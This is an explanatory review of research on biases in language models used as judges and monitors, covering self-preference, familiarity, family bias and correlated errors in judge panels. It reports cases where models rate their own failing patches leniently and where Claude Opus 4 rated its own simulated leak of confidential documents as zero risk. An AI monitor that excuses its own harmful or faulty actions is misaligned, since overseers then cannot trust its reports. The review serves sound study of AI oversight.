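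A model that picks out its own answer in a side-by-side test may not have recognised it. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), models had to pick out their own answers to a set of "security questions". Claude Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude Opus's only about 30% of the time. This would happen if both models picked the answer they thought was better and called it theirs, in which case preference would explain the apparent recognition, rather than the reverse.

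### Familiar wording

The second explanation needs no notion of self. It uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text. To calculate it, take the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens and divide 1 by the result:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

In the earlier example, the model gave "James" a probability of 0.4 and "Monroe" 0.9. The geometric mean is 0.6, so the perplexity is about 1.7. If another answer had two tokens with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, the geometric mean would be 0.2 and the perplexity 5.

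A model generates text by sampling tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity when the same model scores it. If a judge model gives higher scores to low-perplexity text, it will favour its own answers on average. It would raise the score of equally predictable text by another author just as much.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people voted between two models' replies. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two replies, and compared each judge's votes with the human votes in each group. Four of the six judges they could test, all small open models from 2023 with 7 to 13 billion weights, favoured the more predictable reply more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, these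 four voted for their own replies about as often as for other models' replies. The other two judges, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, did not fit the pattern.

GPT-4 was the judge with the largest bias. It agreed with the human vote in 94.5% of cases where people preferred its reply and in 42.5% of cases where they preferred the other one. But OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities, so Wataoka and colleagues could not calculate perplexity for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. They later found that several Llama models also favoured predictable replies more than people did, though other models had written all the replies in that test.

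One of their examples suggests that something besides predictable wording may be involved. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave a list, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the objects around the user. The human voter preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred its own reply. The disclaimer may have been familiar to GPT-4, or it may have learned in training that a good reply includes one. Perplexity cannot separate these explanations, because training a model to write disclaimers also makes them more predictable to it.

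Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured the effect on newer models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. No judge scored its own answers, but judges favoured answers from another model in their own family. Those answers had a perplexity of about 2 for the judge, compared with about 4 for answers from other families. When the researchers added the judge's token probabilities to their statistical model of the votes, the same-family effect fell by 61%. They don't claim that predictability caused that part of the preference, since a well-written answer may be both easier to predict and more deserving of the vote. They also calculated the probabilities from only the first 400 characters of each answer.

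If familiarity matters more than authorship, models that write alike should like each other's writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found this in a re-analysis of an earlier experiment. Five models from 2023 and 2024 had chosen between a person's description of a product, research paper or film and a description by one of the five models. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones, in 77% to 95% of trials, while people chose them in 36%. Żatuchin then estimated that models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from the text's popularity and the model's general preference for model-written text (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The test would almost certainly have detected an effect of five points or more.

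This result is evidence against recognition playing a large role, at least when the alternative is a human text. It fits the familiarity account, but Żatuchin did not measure perplexity. The models may also have learned similar ideas of good writing from similar training, which could explain the result too.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, which tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and eight other recent models, also included an experiment without labels. Each model chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and all ten models then rated the selections. The selections were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind them 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. Yet the researchers found no overall self-preference after controlling for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluding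 two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings for each criterion on two adjacent scores. The paper presents this as evidence against familiarity, because a model's own selection should be the most familiar to it. But Wataoka and colleagues' account concerns predictable wording, and every selection here drew on the same list of ready-made sentences, in shuffled order, so self-preference should disappear in this test if predictable wording drives it.

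### Changing the words

If models favour their own text because they recognise it or find it familiar, disguising the text should weaken the preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each answer gave the chosen option and a short explanation. They kept only cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, the other model's was right, and the verdict stayed the same when the answers were reordered. In these cases, judges that labelled an answer as their own were also more likely to prefer it (correlation 0.63).

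They then used another model to replace two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. This reduced self-recognition and made the judges more likely to choose the correct answer. Thirty human annotators, who compared 500 explanations before and after the change, saw no difference in quality. The replacement also had much less effect when the judge compared two other models' answers. The improvement therefore probably came from disguising the judge's text, not from making it worse.

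Recognition may not be the reason the disguise worked, however. The appendix to the paper reports results for four additional judges:

| Judge | Chose the correct answer, before → after | Recognised its own answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

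Mistral-Small almost always said that the other model had written its answer, yet it preferred its own wrong answer about 73% of the time. It also improved the most, although its recognition score had little room to fall. The code experiment in the same paper gave a similar result. When Mahbub and Feng had another model restyle the code without changing what it did, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in comparisons with GPT-3.5 rose from 23% to 55%, while its recognition score stayed at about 14%. There were only a few such problems, but the result is hard to explain if the disguise works by preventing recognition. Familiarity could explain it, since an unexpected synonym or an unusually written loop makes the text less predictable to the judge.

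In their next experiment, Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Self-recognition and harmful self-preference increased, which is a problem for both explanations. They had expected self-preference to fall further, because there was no difference in style left to recognise. And if judges reward predictable wording, the paraphrase should have helped the rival's answer.

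Mahbub and Feng attribute this to the judge relying on its own view of the correct answer. If a model has concluded that option B is correct, it can identify the answer that supports B as its own, and it will also vote for that answer. Differences in style had partly hidden this agreement, and removing them exposed it. The judge may instead have weakened the rival's argument while paraphrasing it. The human quality check that Mahbub and Feng report covered only the synonym replacements, so it does not rule this out.

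Mahbub and Feng also tested whether style or belief has more influence on a judge's vote. They paired the judge's chosen option with an explanation by the rival, and the rival's correct option with an explanation by the judge. The three stronger judges, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, became more likely to vote for the rival's option when their own explanation supported it. The two weaker judges, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, became less likely to do so. Style can therefore outweigh a strong judge's earlier choice, although belief has more influence when the styles are alike.

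How much rewording helps probably depends on the question. On open-ended requests, *Beyond the Surface* reduced self-preference by a third to a half by rewriting both answers in one style, according to Żatuchin's survey. When a question has one right answer, rewording doesn't change the judge's belief about that answer. Still, replacing two words is easy, and across all the cases where only one answer was correct, it improved accuracy or left it almost unchanged for seven of Mahbub and Feng's nine judges. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell the most, by 2.8 percentage points.

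### Place in the conversation

Khullar and colleagues removed differences in wording and belief by having the same model rate the same action in a fresh conversation, in the response that contained the action, or in the turn after it. They tested ten models on tasks that included writing code, handling email and responding to suspicious messages on a computer.

The code experiments used software problems with automatic tests, which showed which patches worked. In a fresh conversation, the model's ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated a patch from its previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. This means a failing patch outranked a working one in about 11 comparisons in 100, up from about 1 in a fresh conversation. The ranking got worse because the models raised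 their ratings of failing patches, which a reviewer most needs to catch, more than their ratings of working ones.

In a simulation where it could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. It was five to ten times rarer for the rating to be higher when the action was its own. Khullar and colleagues found the bias in all ten models, though not every model showed it in every task. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length did not consistently reduce it.

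The bias was strongest when the model had written the action itself. When the researchers placed another model's patch in the judge's earlier turn, the effect was usually much smaller and often disappeared. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 kept an AUROC of 0.99 on patches by GPT-5, even when the conversation presented them as its own. A monitor tested on a stored set of other models' actions could therefore get an excellent score, then do worse when deployed to judge its own actions.

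Place in the conversation is therefore only part of the cause in these tests, because the text usually has to be the model's own as well. Khullar and colleagues think that the model somehow recognises its answer. Familiarity would also explain the result, since another model's patch is less like what the judge would have written in that turn. But neither recognition nor familiarity can be the whole explanation, because the model's own patch was just as recognisable and familiar in the fresh conversation, where the model rated it more strictly.

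*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found that models correct an error much less often when it appears in their own turn than when it appears in the user's message, even if they did not write it. Tsui put an error such as "1 + 1 = 3" either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, then let the model continue. The "blind spot" is the proportion by which the model's correction rate falls when the error is in its own turn instead of the user's. A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after an error in the user's message, and 28% of the time after the same error in its own turn, would have a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average across 14 open models, none of them trained to reason at length, was 64.5%.

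The models were able to correct many of these errors. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without further training. Tsui traces the problem to the example conversations used in training, most of which don't show the assistant correcting itself. Training on 5,306 examples of self-correction reduced the blind spot by 76%.

Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate an action, while Tsui's models only had to continue a reply. A wrong answer in the user's message invites correction, but the model may treat one in its own reply as finished. Some of the 64.5% may therefore reflect what the model takes its task to be, rather than leniency towards itself. This could also explain why the effect appeared with errors that the model had not made.

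The difference is visible in the model's hidden states. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion weights, Tsui took the hidden state at the last token of each error and averaged the difference between the two placements. Shifting the hidden state along this average difference made the models correct more errors in their own turn. Since the hidden state differs with the speaker, a probe could also score the same sentence differently depending on whose turn it is in. A developer would need to test the probe in the kind of turn where it will be used.

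### Telling the judge who wrote it

Khullar and colleagues found that models' ratings of an insecure patch changed much more when the patch was in the model's own earlier turn than when the model was only told who wrote it. In a fresh conversation, they told each model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or said nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings in these three cases were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. If place matters because it implies authorship, stating the author should have had a similar effect to placing the patch in the model's earlier turn.

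Panickssery and colleagues found that source labels could reverse a model's preference for its own summaries. They labelled each summary with its source, either correctly or with the two names swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones, and GPT-3.5's fell from 0.61 to 0.46. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4's fell only from 0.94 to 0.89. Llama 2's hardly changed on either dataset.

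The experiments disagree partly because they measure preference differently. When a model chooses between two one-sentence summaries of about equal quality, a small bias is enough to change its choice. The same bias might move its rating of an insecure patch by only a fraction of a point. The labels in the summary experiment also named the models, so GPT-4 may have been responding to the reputation of "GPT-4" rather than to the idea that the summary was its own.

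The 2026 label study avoided the second problem by using the phrases "your own selection" and "another language model". On a scale from 1 to 7, selections scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the other, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for selections labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for those labelled as another model's. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered scores for feasibility.

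The experiments with ratings agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. A change of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is 5% of a range from 0 to 10. Khullar and colleagues call the effect of labels weak because they compare it with the much larger effect of place in the conversation, while the label study compares it with zero.

Telling a model that a text is its own can also make it more likely to abandon its current answer. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models an argument against an answer they had chosen. All seven changed their answers more often when the prompt said that the argument was their own earlier reasoning than when it gave no source, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, preferences likewise followed the identity that the prompt assigned to a model, even when that identity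 was false. A developer who asks a model to review a text has little reason to label the text as the model's own.

### What a fresh context fixes

Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the action and the relevant history into a new conversation before asking for a rating. The disadvantage is that the model has to process this material again, whereas a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse the earlier computation.

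A fresh context removes the effect of the text's place in the conversation, but the benefit may be small in ordinary reviewing. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. The F1 score combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors the review found. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session 27.1%, and a second review in the original session 21.7%. Only the gap between the fresh session and the second review was statistically significant.

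The study is small, and Song excluded one of the three runs of the single review because its records could not be verified. With that run included, the fresh session would have been significantly better than the single review too. Using planted errors may also understate the benefit, since Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias on actions the model had really produced. The fresh session still found only 27% of the errors, so most of the missed errors had little to do with where the text appeared.

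A fresh context does not change the model's weights, so familiar wording and false beliefs can still affect the verdict. Tsui also tested errors that models had made on their own, in mathematics and questions of fact, by moving them into the user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A better prompt might expose some of the remaining errors. Others probably come from missing knowledge, and catching those would take an outside source or a judge that does not make the same mistakes.

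## Judges that are related to the model they judge

A different model used as the judge may still miss the generator's mistakes. Two models with different weights can learn the same false claim from the same web pages or from each other's outputs. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer will probably approve it when another model gives it. Two models have correlated errors when they go wrong on the same questions more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

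### What a shared mistake costs

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and we compare two judges that decide which answers to accept. Each accepts 90% of the right answers, or 720. The first judge is unrelated to the generator and accepts 20% of the wrong answers, or 40, so 5.3% of the 760 answers it accepts are wrong. The second is related to the generator and has learned many of the same falsehoods. It accepts 70% of the wrong answers, or 140, so 16.3% of the 860 answers it accepts are wrong. Without a judge, 20% would be wrong.

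Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models share mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking. Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But whatever the reason for the agreement, a judge that chooses the same wrong option can't correct the mistake.

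After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. Accuracy mattered more than company on Helm, where agreement was about 5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. Two accurate models from different companies can therefore agree on their errors more often than two less accurate models from the same company.

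Kim and colleagues also used a judge model's answers as the key for grading other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, and the overstatement was sometimes much larger for models from the judge's own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the judge marked their right answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly itself.

### Similar models get higher marks

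To study this effect in judging, a researcher needs a measure of how alike two models are. Simple agreement won't do, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

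Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options. For example, if two models are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions, their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2)/3, or about 65%. If their observed agreement is 75%, CAPA is 0.28. If the models are each right only half the time, expected agreement is 33%, so the same observed agreement gives a CAPA of 0.63.

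Goel and colleagues had nine open models, with 7 to 72 billion weights, judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. Each model answered every question twice, once with options and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure similarity and accuracy, and the judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

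The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and its score from that judge averaged 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects ability, because models that resemble a capable judge tend to be capable too. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and the two Gemma 2 models, and it was statistically significant for all nine judges. Squaring these figures shows that similarity accounts for 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy does not explain.

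Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of recruiters to prefer candidates like themselves. But a judge could produce this result without any preference for similar models. It had no answer key, so it would give credit for wrong answers that matched its own. Goel and colleagues note that they haven't shown causation, which would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

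As models improve, a judge may become more likely to share the mistakes of the model it judges. Among 130 models on a public leaderboard, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when the researchers compared each model only with similarly accurate models from other developers.

### Judges that grade their own students

Developers often train a small model on text written by a larger one, then use the larger one to grade the result. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied whether this inflates the grade. It considers three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the training data: they are the same model, one was made by further training the other or by training on its outputs, or they belong to the same family.

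In their main experiment, Li and colleagues had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate student copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each teacher's answers, starting from base models to avoid earlier influence from other teachers. They then compared the students in pairs on two sets of chatbot requests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, with each student's teacher as a judge.

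The score is calculated for each student and then averaged over the two. It takes the win rate a student gets from its own teacher, subtracts the average of the win rates it gets from both teachers, and divides the result by that average. If two equally good students each win 60% of comparisons under their own teacher and 40% under the other, the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%.

For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, 16.4% with Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% with GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern. The score measures disagreement between two judges without comparing either to a human verdict, so the result near zero doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama were fair. If both liked the same style, each could overrate the other's student as much as its own.

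Li and colleagues tested more distant relationships with Mistral students and the GPT and Gemini families:

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer learned from the judge's outputs, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer learned from the judge's outputs, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, close versions (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
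| Same family, distant versions (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model learned from the judge and then wrote the training data for a second Mistral model. The judge favoured this second model almost as much as one that learned from it directly. The low score in the last row may be partly due to weaker judges, since noisier verdicts would also lower the score.

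The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, with accuracies of 30% to 53% on tests where guessing would give about 50%. But a small classifier trained to tell the three teachers' students apart was right 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style or formatting, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to between 9% and 10%. These results fit better with the idea that judges favour familiar text than with the idea that they recognise their students' work. What the student copies also seems important, because the score was only 5.2% when students learned from a teacher's choices between two answers instead of from its writing.

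A developer may not know that a judge and a model are related in this way, because few companies disclose where their training text came from. Li and colleagues found no safe amount of such text; the score rose steadily as its share of the training data grew. They also tested remedies on human-labelled comparisons in which GPT-4 judged models trained on outputs from its own family. GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly chose the other. Correcting its scores with a separate calibration set reduced the gap to 7.3 points, but paraphrasing the answers did not reduce it, leaving a gap of 18.7 points.

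Models can also favour others in their family when neither is known to have taught the other. In Awuni and colleagues' tests of four open model families, judges supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. Without a correction for answer quality, Qwen would have looked strongly biased (16 points) and Yi not at all.

Results for other judges are mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges after controlling for quality, but none in Llama or Mistral. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked eight medical answers and placed those from their own family an average of 1.27 positions higher than other judges did, though that average includes each judge's own answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no family bias in GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5 when they graded with a detailed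 rubric. A judge without family bias can still miss errors that it and the related model both make.

### When another family is the better checker

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compares models that check their own answers with judges from the same family and from other families. The study used 37 open models with up to 72 billion weights and nine sets of problems with known answers. Its main measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. This estimates how much accuracy would improve if the generator kept trying until the judge approved an answer. In the example of 1,000 answers, the gain is 94.7 − 80 = 14.7 points for the unrelated judge and 83.7 − 80 = 3.7 points for the related one.

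On average, self-checking gave the smallest gains and checking by a model from another family gave the largest. Models that were better at solving the problems approved more of the wrong answers written by themselves or by models in their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Reasoning training sharpened this contrast in Qwen models. Lu and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason have often checked their work already, so a second check by the same model adds less. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

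The comparison probably overstates the benefit of using a judge from a different model family. A gain can't be larger than the share of answers that were wrong, so a strong model can gain little from checking its own work. Its average gain on other families' answers includes answers from weaker models, which contain more mistakes to catch. A strong model's own mistakes also tend to be on harder questions, the problem Roytburg and colleagues designed their control to solve.

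Lu and colleagues found larger gains for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for questions of fact. A judge can check a completed Sudoku without being able to solve it, but it usually has to know a fact to check it.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared three methods of choosing among the same 12 answers to each question, all written by Qwen3-235B. In the first, Qwen scored its own answers. The second chose the most common of the 12. In the third, four models from different families (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solved the problem once without seeing the 12 answers, and their most common answer determined which of the 12 was chosen. The table shows the percentage of questions each method got right.

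| Question set | Qwen scores its own answers | Most common of Qwen's answers | Agreement of four families | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30.0 | 36.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 62.2 | 65.4 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 26.3 | 33.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 43.9 | 43.8 | 46.2 | 48.9 |

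Self-scoring did worse than counting Qwen's answers on three of the four sets. The four families did best on all four, though their lead over the count on GPQA was not statistically significant. Some of the advantage could come from adding stronger solvers, but Liu also compared groups with the same average accuracy and attributes the benefit to the models making different mistakes. The experiment doesn't show that a model from another family would have scored the 12 answers better than Qwen did, because the other models solved the problems instead of judging the answers.

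Agreement between model families is misleading when they all give the same wrong answer. Liu defines the shared-error floor as the probability that every model is wrong, multiplied by the probability that they then all choose the same wrong answer. Suppose all four models are wrong on the same 30% of questions. If each has a 50% chance of choosing one popular wrong answer, they will all agree on it for 0.3 × 0.5⁴, or about 2% of questions. If the chance is 90%, they will agree on it for about 20%. In Liu's tests, the floor was zero on AIME 2024, 3% on GPQA and 14% on MMLU-Pro, where a fixed list of options makes wrong answers more likely to coincide.

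A judge from another model family can also make answers less accurate. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that experts recommend option B. A second model then read Qwen's reasoning and gave the final answer. Qwen alone was right about 82% of the time across four kinds of cue. Kimi-K2.5 was harder to mislead when it answered alone, scoring 82% when the cue cited experts and 87.5% when it cited a majority. When it checked Qwen's reasoning, it scored only 50% and 40% on those cues. GPT-4o scored 83% and 89% as a checker on the same two cues, but it did not help when the user stated a preferred answer.

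The best single checker raised overall accuracy by only about two points, to 84.4%. Choosing a different checker for each kind of cue worked better, but Wang and colleagues assumed the cue had already been identified. The study also provides little evidence on whether a checker from a different family is better than one from the same family, because its only same-family pair was a 72-billion-weight Qwen model checking a 7-billion-weight one. It does show that a developer needs to test a checker on the generator's actual reasoning, since a good score on its own can be misleading.

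### Panels of judges

The usual remedy for one judge's bias is to take a vote among several, but this doesn't reduce errors that all the judges share. If three judges each approve 20% of wrong answers and make their errors independently, a majority will approve only 10.4%. In the earlier example, with each judge still approving 90% of right answers, the share of accepted answers that are wrong would fall from 5.3% to 2.6%. If all three judges always make the same errors, it stays at 5.3%.

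Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a real panel provides. The nine judges came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people was treated as the correct answer. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the judges provide k/(1 + (k − 1)r) effective votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

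When all nine judges on the panel agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member, and on a second set of sentences the panel scored 77.7%, below its best member's 84.2%. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since many of the items also divided the human annotators. But even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

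Choosing judges from different model families helped little. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The highest correlation (0.60) was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are from different families. All but one of the more elaborate voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. The remaining method closed more of the gap but made results worse on another dataset.

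Newer models are more accurate but seem to share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers, each labeled with the better answer. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Labeling mistakes could explain some of the correlation, because strong judges that all chose the better answer in a mislabeled pair would all be marked wrong.

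Adding weaker judges can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. The errors of frontier models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. A mixed panel of six frontier and five open judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three frontier judges. On a set of safety comparisons, where the frontier judges were less accurate, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% to their 68.0%.

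Models also share errors when they vote on answers instead of judging them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Shared errors also make comparisons between models look more certain than they are. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs of answers, treating the result as 1,000 independent votes will make small differences look significant. In samples of 100 pairs from one category of questions, Hossain and colleagues found that treating votes as independent showed a significant difference in 28% of cases where a test that counted each pair once did not. In mathematics, this happened in at most 2% of cases.

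Panels are still useful. Kohli notes that earlier work found panels of small models better than a single large judge, and that panels generally beat their average member. Pombal and colleagues found that voting can reduce extreme self-preference in rubric grading. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to move each of ten judges towards the group's consensus, which raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. But they acknowledge that this method could strengthen a bias that most judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

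All these tests use fixed answers. Training a generator against a panel, or against an ensemble of reward models, is a harder test because the generator can learn to produce answers that all the judges misjudge. Even for fixed answers, a developer needs some trusted labels to find out which mistakes the judges share and whether the vote is more accurate than the best judge. Without those labels, the developer can't tell which judge is best, but using a panel at least avoids relying on the worst one alone.

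## What research on human self-ratings adds

For decades, psychologists have asked people how good they are at something and compared the answers with test scores or with ratings from people who know them. They found problems that researchers now see in models, such as unreliable standards, answering habits that look like opinions, and statistical patterns that look like bias. Their methods apply to models better than their explanations do, because people have reasons to think well of themselves that nobody has shown language models to have.

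### Too high, or in the wrong order

Self-ratings can be too high on average, which is inflation, or they can put people in the wrong order, which is low validity. Suppose five programmers deserve scores of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of 10. If they rate themselves 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, their ratings are two points too high but rank the group perfectly. If they rate themselves 8, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the average is right, but the ratings have no correlation with skill. Subtracting the same amount from every rating can correct inflation, but it can't change the order.

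If a judge inflates every score by the same amount, a developer can still use it to choose the best of several answers. The inflation becomes a problem when the developer merges every code change that scores above 7, because a judge that adds two points would let through changes that deserve a 6.

The more generous judge can also be the more valid one. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire writes that friends and relatives consistently rated participants more favourably than the participants rated themselves, but were better at telling the most intelligent, attractive and creative participants from the least. A developer who chose between two judges only by how generous they were on average could therefore pick the less valid one.

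### How closely self-ratings follow ability

Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities*, combined 22 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies). The average correlation between self-rated ability and measured performance was 0.29. Mabe and West (1982) had found the same average in an early meta-analysis of 55 studies, though results varied widely from study to study.

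If self-ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.29 means that when two people are picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating is the better performer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The last column of the table gives this percentage for each kind of ability.

| Ability | Meta-analyses | Average correlation | Chance that the higher self-rater performs better |
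|---|---|---|---|
| Language competence | 1 | 0.63 | 72% |
| Academic ability | 7 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Sports ability | 2 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Vocational skills | 6 | 0.26 | 58% |
| Medical skills | 1 | 0.22 | 57% |
| Memory | 1 | 0.15 | 55% |
| Nonverbal skills | 1 | 0.09 | 53% |

Zell and Krizan think feedback explains much of the range. People learning a language constantly find out whether others understand them, while people who try to detect lies by looking at someone's eyes rarely learn whether they were right.

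Specific self-ratings, such as how well someone shoots free throws, also had a higher average correlation with performance (0.28) than broad ones, such as how athletic someone is (0.18). People rated themselves somewhat more accurately on simple tasks (0.32) than on complex ones (0.20). It made almost no difference whether they rated themselves before the task (0.27) or after it (0.29). Zell and Krizan suggest this is because people who already think they are bad at something find the same task harder, which confirms their belief. Zell and Krizan compared averages without testing the differences for significance, and several of the comparisons rest on only two to four meta-analyses.

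The tests are imperfect too, which lowers the correlations. In ten meta-analyses that reported results with and without correcting for measurement error, the correction raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.35, so self-knowledge still looks modest. These correlations don't measure whether people rate themselves too highly, because adding two points to every self-rating would leave them unchanged.

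### Employees and their supervisors

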